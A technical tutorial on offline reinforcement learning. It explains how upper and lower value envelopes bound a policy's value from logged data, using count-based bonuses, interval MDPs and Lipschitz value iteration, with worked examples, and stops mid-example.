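# Upper and lower value envelopes in offline reinforcement learning

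## Judging a policy from data gathered by another policy

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation. The aim is to find a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. The program usually finds that rule by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it has only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides from the University of Washington, Jamieson gives reasons for accepting that restriction: a program that experimented with doses in intensive care could harm patients, trials on a real robot arm use up time and hardware, and sometimes the environment that produced the records no longer exists.

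Upper and lower value envelopes are two functions computed from the dataset, one meant to lie above a policy's true value in every situation and the other below it. The distance between them measures how much uncertainty about that value remains given the data. Explaining how single estimates go wrong, and therefore why it helps to compute two functions, requires the standard model of the problem and a small example.

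### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Some texts drop the discount and stop the process after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. With a discount, 1/(1−γ) acts as the horizon, since rewards much further off than that add little to the total.

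For example, a factory machine may be working or worn. A working machine runs, and someone must decide whether to repair a worn one or run it anyway.

| State | Action | Average reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | run | 6 | working or worn, with equal chance |
| worn | repair | −1 | working |
| worn | run | 0 (6 one time in four, otherwise −2) | worn |

The discount factor γ is 0.8, so the effective horizon is 5 steps. The value V^π(s) is the expected total of discounted rewards from state s under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a and later actions follow π. The policy value J(π) is V^π at the starting state, here a working machine.

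Nobody has to add up infinitely many rewards to find these numbers. The total from now on equals the first reward plus γ times the total from the next step on, and the expected total from the next step on is just the value of the next state. This gives the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V^π at the next state s′)

For the policy that always repairs a worn machine, it becomes two equations:

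V(worn) = −1 + 0.8 × V(working)

V(working) = 6 + 0.8 × (½ V(working) + ½ V(worn))

Substituting the first equation into the second gives V(working) = 5.6 + 0.72 × V(working), so V(working) = 20 and V(worn) = 15. The policy value is 20. Running a worn machine once and then returning to the repair policy is worth 0 + 0.8 × 15 = 12, less than the 15 from repairing. The policy that never repairs earns nothing on average once the machine is worn, and its value is 10 by the same calculation.

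The right-hand side of the Bellman equation defines the Bellman operator, which takes any guess at the Q-function and returns the reward plus the discounted guess at the next state. Q^π is its fixed point, the only function it leaves unchanged. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that each application multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ, so repeated applications converge to Q^π from any starting point. In the machine example, starting from zero under the repair policy, the largest error in the state values falls from 20 to 16 to 12 in two applications. A second version of the operator uses the best available action at the next state instead of the policy's action. Its fixed point is Q*, the Q-function of the optimal policy, which in this example is the repair policy. Q-learning applies this version to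 recorded transitions instead of known probabilities.

### The dataset and what it covers

An offline dataset is a list of records (s, a, r, s′), each giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The behavior policy produced the records, and the target policy is the one being evaluated. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's value, J(π), from the behavior policy's records.

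Suppose the factory log holds 12,000 records: 8,000 runs of a working machine, 3,999 repairs, and one run of a worn machine. Suppose also that the averages of the two large groups are exactly right, so the only uncertainty comes from the single record. This log is excellent for evaluating the repair policy but nearly worthless for evaluating the policy that never repairs.

Coverage is the match between the data and the states and actions a policy would visit. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure it with a coefficient C_π. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of discounted time the target policy spends there by the pair's share of the data, and C_π is the largest of these ratios. It is infinite if the data omit a pair that the policy visits. The repair policy spends 5/7 of its discounted time running a working machine and 2/7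 repairing, against about 2/3 and 1/3 in the log, so its coefficient is about 1.07. The never-repair policy spends 2/3 of its discounted time running a worn machine, a pair that makes up one record in 12,000, so its coefficient is 8,000. In the guarantee that Jiang and Xie derive for one evaluation method, the number of records needed grows in proportion to C_π.

Good coverage of every possible policy is a strong requirement. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the example of Go, where some policy can reach almost any state and action, so a dataset covering all of them would have to be enormous. Real logs cover what the people or programs that produced them usually did.

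Importance sampling, a classical way to evaluate a target policy, ignores states and reweights whole recorded runs. It multiplies the total reward of each H-step run by a weight, which is the product over the steps of the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behavior policy's probability of it. The average of these weighted rewards is correct in expectation as long as the behavior policy gives some chance to every action the target policy might take. However, the product of ratios can make the estimate very unreliable. Jiang and Xie consider a process with one state and two actions, in which the behavior policy tosses a fair coin and the target policy always takes the first action. Each step multiplies the weight by 2 or by 0. With 20 steps, about one run in a million gets a weight of about a million and the rest get zero, although a modest log would be enough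 to learn the reward of each action. In general, if the ratio can reach C at each step, the number of runs needed can grow like C^H. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that two standard refinements can still have errors of order 2^H or need on the order of 2^H runs. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that weighting each reward only by the steps before it does not always reduce the variance. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports vanishing estimates or exploding variance on simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps, even though 90% of the logged actions came from the target policy.

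Learning a Q-function avoids the product by using the overlap between runs that pass through the same states. The envelopes use this approach too. However, *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that fitted Q-evaluation, the standard method of this kind, can give badly biased estimates where coverage is poor.

### How one lucky record spreads

Suppose we run Q-learning on the factory log, and the single record of running a worn machine is a lucky one with a reward of 6, which happens one time in four. We start the algorithm from the true optimal values to give it the best possible start.

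| Round | Estimated value, worn | Estimated value, working |
|---|---|---|
| start (true values) | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 22.6 |
| limit | 30 | 30 |

In the first round, the estimate for running a worn machine becomes 6 + 0.8 × 15 = 18. Repairing is still worth 15, so the maximum switches to running. The error then grows each round, because the recorded next state is again "worn" and the inflated value goes back into its own calculation. From the second round, the error also reaches the working state, even though nothing is wrong with the 8,000 records there, because the Bellman equation copies value backwards from later states to earlier ones, including any errors.

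The resulting policy never makes repairs. Its estimated value is 30, but its true value is 10, and a different policy would have achieved 20.

It is tempting to blame the lucky draw. But consider the unlucky ones as well. If the single record shows −2, as it does three times in four, Q-learning keeps repairing and estimates 20, which is correct. Averaged over the draws, the estimate is 22.5 and the policy delivers 17.5. The maximum keeps the error when it is flattering and discards it when it is not. Evaluating the never-repair policy on its own involves no maximum and shows no such bias: the estimate is 30 one time in four and 3⅓ otherwise, which averages to the true 10. (It is also never anywhere near 10.)

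More records of a well-sampled option do not prevent mistakes about a rarely sampled one. Jamieson gives an example with two options that pay 1 with probability 1/2 and 1/8, where the data contain 10,000 records of the first and one of the second. With probability 1/8, the single record is a success, so the second option has an average of 1 and a learner that picks the highest average chooses it. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for two options with noisy rewards that average 1 and 0, where the worse option has exactly one record. Picking the option with the higher observed average has an expected loss of at least 0.075, however many records there are of the better option.

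*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed that when an action is missing from the data, Q-learning with a table of values leaves its value at whatever number the programmer entered at the start. If that number is 24 for running a worn machine, the estimated value of the worn state is 24 instead of 15, and that of the working state rises from 20 to 26. A neural network instead extrapolates from similar actions, and Fujimoto and colleagues called the resulting errors extrapolation error. Training does not correct them because, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) points out, the training loss never directly penalizes errors at actions outside the data.

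Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated hopping robot and DDPG, an algorithm that trains one neural network as the Q-function and another as the policy. In one experiment, two copies of DDPG learned from the same records, but only one controlled the robot. The other did markedly worse in every trial. In another experiment, DDPG learned from a million of an expert's transitions. It soon drifted to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

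Only the copy in control could correct its overestimates by acting on them. When an online learner overrates an action, it tries the action, receives less reward than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. An offline learner gets no such correction because it cannot try the action. The same algorithm can therefore be sound online and unusable offline, and a learner with fixed data needs to account explicitly for what it has not seen.

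Good coverage reduces the backward copying of errors in Q-learning but does not eliminate it. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared two versions of offline Q-learning on datasets with uniform coverage. One uses its own value estimate after every step, and the other first adds up several recorded rewards. On long tasks, the single-step version built up large errors in its Q-function.

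### One number or two

The estimates are 20 for the repair policy and 30 for the policy that never repairs. An evaluator who sees only these numbers cannot tell that the first is based on thousands of relevant records and the second on one.

Testing how well the estimated Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation on the log does not help either. The fit is perfect, because the lucky record is the only evidence about running a worn machine. Measured against the true averages, the function is off by 6 at that state-action pair, but the behavior policy visited the pair so rarely that the mean squared error across the log is only 0.003. Jiang and Xie show that the resulting error in J(π) is exactly 1/(1−γ) times the average Bellman error, where the average is over the states and actions the target policy visits rather than those in the log. The never-repair policy spends two thirds of its time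 at the bad pair, so the error is 5 × ⅔ × 6 = 20, which is the difference between 30 and 10.

A better estimator cannot fully solve this problem. A second factory where running a worn machine always earns 6 could produce exactly the same log, and there the never-repair policy really is worth 30. No calculation on the log alone can determine which factory produced it, but a single estimate still gives only one value.

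Giving a lower and an upper bound on the true J(π) avoids that problem. The bounds could be close together, around 20, for the repair policy, but they would have to be far apart for the never-repair policy. That wide gap would itself be useful, because it would show the evaluator that the policy's value cannot be determined from the log. Pessimistic methods keep only the lower bound. The bounds must be valid, meaning that the true value lies between them, and should be tight, meaning that the gap is small. An interval from the lowest conceivable value to the highest is always valid but useless. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning guarantees that hold with high probability, recommends estimating intervals rather than trying to improve the policy when coverage is poor, and deploying no new policy until more data arrive. On the factory log, that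 would mean leaving the repair policy in place until someone had run a worn machine more than once.

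## What upper and lower envelopes are, and how visit counts produce them

An upper envelope for a policy π is a function Q_up, and a lower envelope is a function Q_low, such that Q_low(s,a) ≤ Q^π(s,a) ≤ Q_up(s,a) at every state s and action a. Writing down a valid pair takes no data. If every reward in the factory lies between −2 and 6, then with a discount factor of 0.8 every possible discounted total lies between −10 and 30, so the constant functions −10 and 30 are envelopes for any policy. Data can bring the two functions closer together.

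Envelopes are computed from a random sample, and an unrepresentative sample can put one of them on the wrong side of the true value. The analyst therefore picks a small failure rate δ, and the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ both inequalities hold at all states and actions simultaneously. The guarantee has to cover them all at once because, on average, about five in a hundred separate 95% intervals would miss the true value, and a single miss can propagate through the Bellman equation to the starting state.

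### Which value the envelopes enclose

When the goal is to evaluate a given policy π, the envelopes should enclose Q^π. Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, enclose Q* instead, because they want to prepare a program that will later learn by trial and error. No policy beats the optimal one, so an upper envelope for Q* is also an upper bound on every policy's Q-function. A lower envelope for Q* may not be a lower bound on another policy's Q-function. In the factory example, the optimal value at the start is 20, so 19 is a valid lower bound on it, but the never-repair policy is worth only 10.

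Given a bracket at every state and action, averaging Q_up and Q_low over the policy's actions at the starting state gives a bracket on the policy value J(π). A bracket on J(π) does not give one at every state and action. In the factory log, the records of working machines and repairs determine that the repair policy's value is 20, but not what happens if someone runs a worn machine once and then goes back to repairing. The reward could be anything from −2 to 6, and the machine could end up worn (worth 15) or working (worth 20), so Q^π for that action could be anything from −2 + 0.8 × 15 = 10 to 6 + 0.8 × 20 = 22. The policy value does not depend on this Q^π, because the policy never takes that action.

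An interval on J(π) is therefore enough to evaluate a policy, and it may be tight even when the envelopes are wide at some state-action pairs. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports such an interval, though it computes it from an upper and a lower Q-function. Comparing actions state by state requires upper and lower bounds at every state-action pair.

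### Quantities that look like envelopes

Several other methods produce a band of values, or something with the same name, without bounding the true value.

A common one is the spread of an ensemble. The analyst trains several Q-functions on resampled copies of the data or from different random starting points, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. If the factory log's single record of running a worn machine is the lucky one, a resample of 12,000 records drawn with replacement contains it at least once about 63% of the time. Every Q-function trained on a resample with that record sees the same reward of 6 and values the never-repair policy at about 30. Their close agreement is not evidence that the true value is near 30, and in fact it is 10. With neural networks, the spread often grows away from the data, which makes it a useful warning, but the true value can still lie outside it.

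Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the total reward instead of its average. The quantiles of that distribution describe how much the outcome varies from one run to the next, and more data does not reduce that variation. Running a worn machine gives a reward of 6 one time in four and −2 otherwise, so the 10% quantile of the reward is −2 and the 90% quantile is 6. With a million records, the quantiles are still −2 and 6, while a 95% interval for the average reward is the estimate plus or minus about 0.01. Envelopes bound the average, so the gap between them can shrink to zero as the data grows.

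The name can also mislead, because *BAIL* (Best-Action Imitation Learning; Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) uses "upper envelope of the data" for a curve fitted to observed returns. BAIL first records the return of every state in the dataset, which is the discounted reward that followed it in that run. It then fits a neural network V as closely as possible to these returns while keeping V(s) at or above the observed return at every recorded state. A penalty on large network weights makes the curve smoother. A very strong penalty flattens it to a constant at the highest return in the dataset, while a large enough network with no penalty passes through every recorded return. In practice, training allows small violations of the constraint but penalizes falling below a return 1,000 times as heavily as lying above it. BAIL then keeps the quarter of the records whose returns are closest to the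 curve and trains a policy to imitate their actions.

This curve bounds the observed returns, but it is not a confidence bound and need not bound a policy's value. BAIL assumes a deterministic environment, where anyone can repeat a recorded run exactly. Each observed return is then at most the optimal value of its state, so where the curve just touches the best returns, it is at or below the optimal value, despite being called an upper envelope. In a random environment such as the factory, a lucky run can produce a return above the optimal value. BAIL is designed to pick good actions to copy, and it had the highest score on most of the 22 simulated-robot datasets in the comparison.

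### The bonus in the simplest case

The simplest way to get bounds from data is to count records. For example, a log might cover a single decision between two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. It holds 400 records of action A with an average reward of 0.6, and 4 records of action B with an average of 0.9.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a margin for each average. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the true mean lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. This margin is the bonus. Adding it to the average gives an upper bound and subtracting it gives a lower one. With δ = 0.05:

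| Action | Records | Average | Bonus | Interval | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| B | 4 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.22 to 1.58 | 0.22 to 1.0 |

Clipping an interval means cutting off the part that lies outside the possible range. No mean reward exceeds 1, so clipping B's interval at 1 keeps it valid and reduces the gap between its bounds from 1.36 to 0.78. The average is then much closer to the upper bound than to the lower one. The intervals for A and B overlap, so the log is not enough to determine which action is better. Ranking the actions by their lower bounds would favor A, while ranking them by their upper bounds would favor B.

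Halving a bonus takes four times as many records. Bonuses grow slowly with the number of intervals that must hold together, because δ appears inside a logarithm. For both intervals in the table to hold together with probability 95%, each may fail with probability at most 2.5%, which raises the bonuses from 0.068 to 0.074 and from 0.68 to 0.74. For a million intervals to hold together with probability 95%, the bonuses need to be only about 2.2 times as large as for a single interval.

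### From one step to many

In a long sequence of decisions, the value of an action depends on the values of later states, which are uncertain too. Monotonicity, a property of the Bellman operator, lets us extend bounds on one step to the whole sequence.

Let B^π be the Bellman operator of policy π. If two functions satisfy f ≤ g at every state and action, then B^πf ≤ B^πg everywhere too. The rewards cancel in the difference B^πg − B^πf, leaving γ times an average of g − f, which cannot be negative because g − f is never negative. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) gives this proof. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the same property for the operator that uses the best next action. The property holds for that operator because raising some numbers in a list can never lower the largest of them.

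The central lemma follows:

**If f ≥ B^πf at every state and action, then f ≥ Q^π at every state and action. If f ≤ B^πf at every state and action, then f ≤ Q^π at every state and action.**

The proof starts from f ≥ B^πf. Because B^π is monotone, applying it to both sides gives B^πf ≥ B^π(B^πf), and repeating this gives f ≥ B^πf ≥ (B^π)²f ≥ …. By the convergence result of Chen and colleagues, this sequence converges to Q^π, so f ≥ Q^π. Reversing every inequality proves the second half.

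The factory's repair policy has true values of 20 for a working machine and 15 for a worn one. Suppose someone guesses 23 and 19. The same argument applies to state values, and one Bellman update gives

working: 6 + 0.8 × (½ × 23 + ½ × 19) = 22.8

worn: −1 + 0.8 × 23 = 17.4

Both numbers are below the guess, so by the lemma 23 and 19 are upper bounds. Another update gives 22.08 and 17.24, and further updates fall towards 20 and 15. The check took one step of arithmetic and did not require the true values. A guess can fail the check and still be an upper bound. For example, 30 and 15 are upper bounds, but they fail because the update for a worn machine is −1 + 0.8 × 30 = 23, which is more than 15.

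The lemma also makes it possible to find J(π) by maximizing over functions. Every function with f ≤ B^πf lies at or below Q^π, and Q^π satisfies the condition with equality, so J(π) is the highest starting value among such functions. Tang and colleagues use this fact but impose the inequality only at the recorded states and actions. This allows more functions, so the highest starting value cannot decrease and is an upper bound on J(π). The functions must then be restricted in some other way to keep the bound finite.

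Applying B^π exactly requires the true transition probabilities. Suppose instead that an operator computed from the data always returns at least as much as B^π. Its fixed point f is then at least B^πf, so f is an upper envelope by the lemma. Similarly, the fixed point of an operator that never returns more than B^π is a lower envelope. It is therefore enough to bound a single Bellman update from above and below, because the lemma extends these bounds to the remaining steps.

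In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) build the lower envelope for the operator that uses the best next action. They estimate the transition probabilities from visit counts, compute the expected next value and subtract a penalty. If a state-action pair never appears in the data, they set its next value to the lowest value of any state. A penalty that depends on how much the next values vary can grow when one of those values rises, and subtracting it could then lower the update and break monotonicity. To prevent this, they cut the highest next values down to a chosen quantile before averaging. They prove that the resulting operator is monotone, shrinks differences between value functions by the factor γ and has a unique fixed point.

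### Upper-lower value iteration

Reboul and Halconruy compute the upper and lower envelopes together. Their decision process has a fixed number of steps H and finitely many states and actions. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are known, so only the transition probabilities are unknown. The data are K independent runs of one behavior policy.

1. Split the runs at random into H groups of about K/H runs each, and use group h only for step h.
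2. In group h, count N(s,a), the number of runs that took action a in state s at step h, and N(s,a,s′), the number of those that moved on to s′. The estimated probability of moving to s′ is N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a).
3. Set V_up and V_low to zero after step H, since no reward remains.
4. Go backwards from step H to step 1. For each state and action, compute a bonus b(s,a) and set
   - Q_up(s,a) = r(s,a) + estimated average of V_up at the next state + b(s,a)
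   - Q_low(s,a) = r(s,a) + estimated average of V_low at the next state − b(s,a)
5. Set V_up(s) to the largest Q_up(s,a) over the actions and V_low(s) to the largest Q_low(s,a), then go back one step.

This version brackets Q*. Replacing the two maxima in line 5 with averages over the target policy's actions brackets Q^π.

The bonus at step h is

b(s,a) = 2√(vℓ/N) + (14/3)(H − h)ℓ/N

with a cap at H − h, the most reward that can follow step h. Here N is the count for the pair, v is the variance of V_up or V_low over the recorded next states, whichever is larger, and ℓ is the logarithm of 8 × states × actions × H/δ. Unlike Hoeffding's margin, this formula rewards predictability: if all the recorded next states have similar values, v is small and so is the main term. The logarithm makes the bonuses hold at every pair and for both envelopes at once. Pairs with no record or only one get the cap.

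For a sense of scale, take 10 steps, 30 states, 3 actions and δ = 0.05, which makes ℓ about 11.9. At step 5, where at most 5 units of reward can follow, and with next values that have a standard deviation of 1, the bonuses are:

| Records of the pair | Bonus |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5 (the cap) |
| 100 | 3.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |

Fifty records therefore give envelopes no tighter than no records would, because the second term of the formula is large when N is small. That term falls quickly as N grows, in proportion to 1/N.

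The proof that the envelopes are valid goes backwards from the last step. After step H all values are zero, so V_low ≤ V* ≤ V_up holds. Suppose it holds at step h + 1. Q* at step h equals the reward plus the true average of V* at the next state. Replacing V* with V_up cannot decrease this average, by monotonicity. The estimated average of V_up differs from the true one by at most the bonus, so the reward plus the estimated average plus the bonus, which is Q_up, is at least Q*. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that Q_low is at most Q*. Taking the maximum over actions preserves both inequalities, so the bounds on V* hold at step h. Because the process ends after H steps, the proof needs no limit, unlike the lemma.

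The proof assumes that both value functions stay between zero and the largest reward still available, but the listed updates do not ensure this. For example, an unseen state-action pair at the next-to-last step can get a reward of 1, an estimated next value of 1 and a bonus of 1, for a total of 3, although two steps can give at most 2. Clipping both functions to the possible range after every step fixes this. The bracket stays valid because the true value always lies in that range, and clipping never widens the gap.

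The proof depends on the random split in line 1. The bonus limits how far an average over N sampled next states can be from the true average, and the inequality behind it requires the function being averaged not to depend on the sample. Without the split, V_up at step h + 1 would depend on the sample. For example, if many runs happened to move from s to s′, the estimated probability of s′ would rise, and the extra records at s′ would shrink the bonus there and change V_up(s′). With the split, V_up at step h + 1 is computed from different runs than the ones that supply the next states at step h, so it does not depend on those next states.

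This split leaves each step only 1/H of the runs. With 6,000 runs and 10 steps, each step gets 600, which makes the main term of the bonus √10 (about 3.2) times as large as it would be with all 6,000. Reboul and Halconruy acknowledge that more efficient procedures have replaced this kind of split, but they keep it for simplicity.

Reboul and Halconruy also assume that the behavior policy reaches every state at every step with at least some minimum probability. This is meant to make the envelopes tight everywhere, including at bad actions. The envelopes are valid without it, because a state-action pair with no records gets the cap. They pass only the envelopes to the later learning program and discard the records, which may be confidential. That program uses the upper envelope to rule out actions. If the data covered only what the optimal policy does, the upper bound for every other action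 would stay near the maximum, H, and the program could rule out none of them. The formal condition mentions only states, but the bonus depends on counts of state-action pairs, so the behavior policy must also try every action often enough.

### What determines the gap

For a fixed policy, the gap follows a simple rule. Both envelopes use the same rewards, the same estimated probabilities, the same policy and the same bonus. Subtracting the update for Q_low from the update for Q_up cancels the rewards and leaves

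gap(s,a) = 2b(s,a) + estimated average gap at the next state and action

This is a Bellman equation with 2b in place of the reward, so the gap is the policy's Q-function under that reward. At the starting state, the gap is twice the total bonus the policy is expected to collect in the estimated model. Clipping can make it smaller.

Suppose a policy runs for 10 steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the bonus is 0.05 at every state-action pair the policy visits. Each step adds 0.1 to the gap between the policy's upper and lower values, so the total gap is 1.0, out of a possible range of 10.

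Now suppose that the policy meets an unseen pair at step 3 with probability 0.1. Nothing is known about the reward there or about anything that follows, so the bracket at that pair runs from 0 to 8, the most that steps 3 to 10 can pay. The gap has three parts. Steps 1 and 2 add 0.2. With probability 0.9 the policy continues on familiar ground, where steps 3 to 10 have a gap of 0.8, which contributes 0.72. With probability 0.1 the gap is 8, which contributes 0.8. The total is 1.72. The timing also affects the size:

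| Where the policy meets an unseen pair (probability 0.1) | Gap in the policy value |
|---|---|
| nowhere | 1.00 |
| step 9 | 1.18 |
| step 3 | 1.72 |
| step 1 | 1.90 |

An unseen pair early in the run is worse because more of the possible reward comes after it.

With a discount, the average gap at the next step is also multiplied by γ. In the factory, Reboul and Halconruy's rule would treat the single record of running a worn machine as no information. Under the never-repair policy, the value of a worn machine can then be anywhere from −10 to 30, a gap of 40. A working machine adds no bonus, since the log determines its behavior exactly, but half the time it becomes worn. Its gap satisfies gap = 0.8 × (½ × gap + ½ × 40), which gives 26⅔. The policy value is therefore bracketed between 3⅓ and 30, and the true value is 10. For the repair policy, which never runs a worn machine, the gap is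 zero.

Under this rule, the gap for a single policy depends only on the bonuses at pairs that the policy visits. The log can be empty elsewhere, so evaluating one policy needs much less data coverage than Reboul and Halconruy require. For Q*, the rule becomes an inequality because the upper and lower envelopes may reach their maxima at different actions. Reboul and Halconruy show that the gap is at most twice the expected total bonus of the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q_up.

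They use this to derive a formula for the gap in terms of the number of runs, but the formula is very loose. With the same 10 steps, 30 states and 3 actions, a million runs, and every pair at a step receiving at least 5% of them, it allows a gap of about 32, more than three times the largest possible total reward. The bonuses themselves give a much smaller bound. The split leaves 100,000 runs per step, and hence about 5,000 records for the rarest pairs, so if the next values have a standard deviation of 1, the gap is at most about 2.8. The formula gives a larger figure because it replaces the observed variances with a worst case and halves the expected counts in case some pairs are visited less often than expected. For a real dataset, it makes more sense to compute the envelopes and look at the gap than to rely on the general guarantee.

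### Intervals on the model instead of the value

Computing a lower and an upper value side by side is older than offline reinforcement learning. Dean, Givan and Leach used both values to simplify planning problems with too many states in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (1997 conference paper, online 2013). They merged states that behave almost alike into blocks. Since the states in a block have slightly different transition probabilities, each transition in the smaller model has an interval of possible probabilities. They called the result a bounded-parameter Markov decision process, meaning the family of all ordinary decision processes that fit the intervals. Givan, Leach and Dean later devoted a journal article to the idea, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000).

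Their algorithm, interval value iteration, computes the lower bound by ranking the states by their current lower values and choosing, within the intervals, the transition probabilities that favor the worst states. It then applies one ordinary Bellman update with those probabilities, ranks the states again by their new values, and repeats. It computes the upper bound the same way, but with probabilities that favor the best states. Dean and colleagues report that for a fixed policy, the results converge to lower and upper bounds on its value over the whole family. Another version handles the optimal value. The policy that is best according to the lower values achieves at least those values in every member of the family, and no other policy has a higher guaranteed value.

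Suppose the chance that a working machine becomes worn is between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the repair policy, the worn state has the lower value, so the lower bound uses 0.6 and the upper bound uses 0.4. Solving the two sets of equations gives a policy value between 18.6 and 21.5. The original model's value of 20, computed with a chance of 0.5, is within this range.

In principle, running this algorithm on confidence intervals for the estimated probabilities would give envelopes for offline data, but they can be much wider than necessary because the algorithm uses the worst case for every probability at once. Suppose an action has 10,000 records and leads to 100 equally likely next states, half with value 0 and half with value 1. A 95% interval for each probability extends about 0.002 to either side. To compute the lower bound, the algorithm moves that much probability from each of the 50 states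 with value 1 to the states with value 0, which puts the bound about 0.1 below the true average. Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the average value gives a margin of 0.014, about seven times smaller, because sampling errors in the individual probabilities mostly cancel. Upper-lower value iteration has this advantage because it attaches a bonus to the value.

Interval models are still used where the intervals come from engineering limits or from merging states. *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines a Bellman operator that acts on lower and upper values together, and *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) describes software that speeds up the calculations. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses separate lower and upper updates to bound the probability that a system meets a specification.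 States that are certain to succeed keep the value 1, states that are certain to fail keep 0, and all others start with a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1. This problem has no discount, so a state that can only return to itself would keep its initial upper value. The algorithm prevents this by identifying the certain states in advance and multiplying each upper update by a factor slightly below 1.

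Count-based bonuses are useful only when the data contain repeated visits to the same state and action. A robot arm with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same position, so every pair in its log has a count of one and all others have a count of zero. Upper-lower value iteration would give all these pairs the maximum bonus. The envelopes would still be valid, but with rewards between 0 and 1 the gap between them would be as wide as the range of possible totals, however long the robot had been running.

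## Envelopes from the assumption that value changes smoothly

If values change gradually, a record of one state-action pair can limit what the value could be at a nearby pair, even if no pair repeats in the data. Tang and colleagues use this assumption to build envelopes. They search over functions that satisfy the Bellman inequality at the records, and they limit how steep the functions may be to keep the bounds finite.

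Measuring how steeply a function changes requires a distance between its inputs. Write x for a state-action pair (s,a), and let d(x,x′) be the distance between two pairs, such as the straight-line distance between two lists of joint angles and motor forces. A function f is Lipschitz with constant η if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ η × d(x,x′) for every two pairs, so η limits the change in value per unit of distance. The constant depends on how distance is measured. For example, switching the angles from radians to degrees makes distances between angles about 57 times as large, so a function of the angles alone has a constant about 57 times smaller.

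Suppose that u₁, …, uₙ are upper bounds on Q^π at the n recorded pairs and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are lower bounds. If Q^π is Lipschitz with constant η, its value at another pair x can exceed its value at the record xⱼ by at most η × d(x,xⱼ). This holds for every record, so the smallest of the resulting limits is an upper bound, and the largest of the corresponding lower limits is a lower bound:

Q_up(x) = the minimum over j of uⱼ + η × d(x,xⱼ)

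Q_low(x) = the maximum over j of ℓⱼ − η × d(x,xⱼ)

Given the bounds at the records, no tighter envelopes are possible, because Q_up is Lipschitz with constant η and never exceeds uⱼ at the record xⱼ. Similarly, Q_low is Lipschitz with constant η and never falls below the lower bound at any record.

### Lipschitz value iteration

The bounds at the records come from the Bellman equation. Tang and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic, so each record is an exact fact about it. Their algorithm, Lipschitz value iteration, has four steps:

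1. For each record i, compute dᵢ, the average distance from the recorded pair to the next pair, which consists of the next state and an action that π chooses there. Set uᵢ = (rᵢ + γηdᵢ)/(1−γ) and ℓᵢ = (rᵢ − γηdᵢ)/(1−γ).
2. Build Q_up and Q_low from these numbers with the two formulas above.
3. Replace uᵢ with rᵢ plus γ times the average of Q_up over the policy's actions at the next state. Do the same for ℓᵢ with Q_low.
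4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average Q_up and Q_low over the starting states and the policy's actions there to get a bracket on J(π).

The starting values are valid because the next pair's value is on average at most Q^π(xᵢ) + ηdᵢ. The Bellman equation then gives Q^π(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ + γ(Q^π(xᵢ) + ηdᵢ), and solving for Q^π(xᵢ) gives the formula in step 1. The values stay valid in later rounds because the Bellman operator is monotone.

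Tang and colleagues also prove that, from these starting values, the upper envelope never rises and the lower one never falls, so the iteration can stop after any round and still give valid bounds. After t rounds, the upper bound on J(π) is within Cγ^t/(1−γ) of its limit, where C is the largest change in any uᵢ during the first round. With γ = 0.95, this distance is at most about 0.12C after 100 rounds.

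This guarantee has no failure rate δ because there is no sampling error. The records also need not be independent. They can come from several unknown policies, or from one that changed while collecting data.

### A worked example on a line

Consider a cart on a track whose position x is a number between 0 and 1. The target policy always takes the same action, so the position alone identifies the state-action pair. Let γ = 0.5 and η = 2. The dataset has two records:

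- At x = 0, the reward is 1 and the cart stays at 0.
- At x = 1, the reward is 0 and the cart moves to 0.5.

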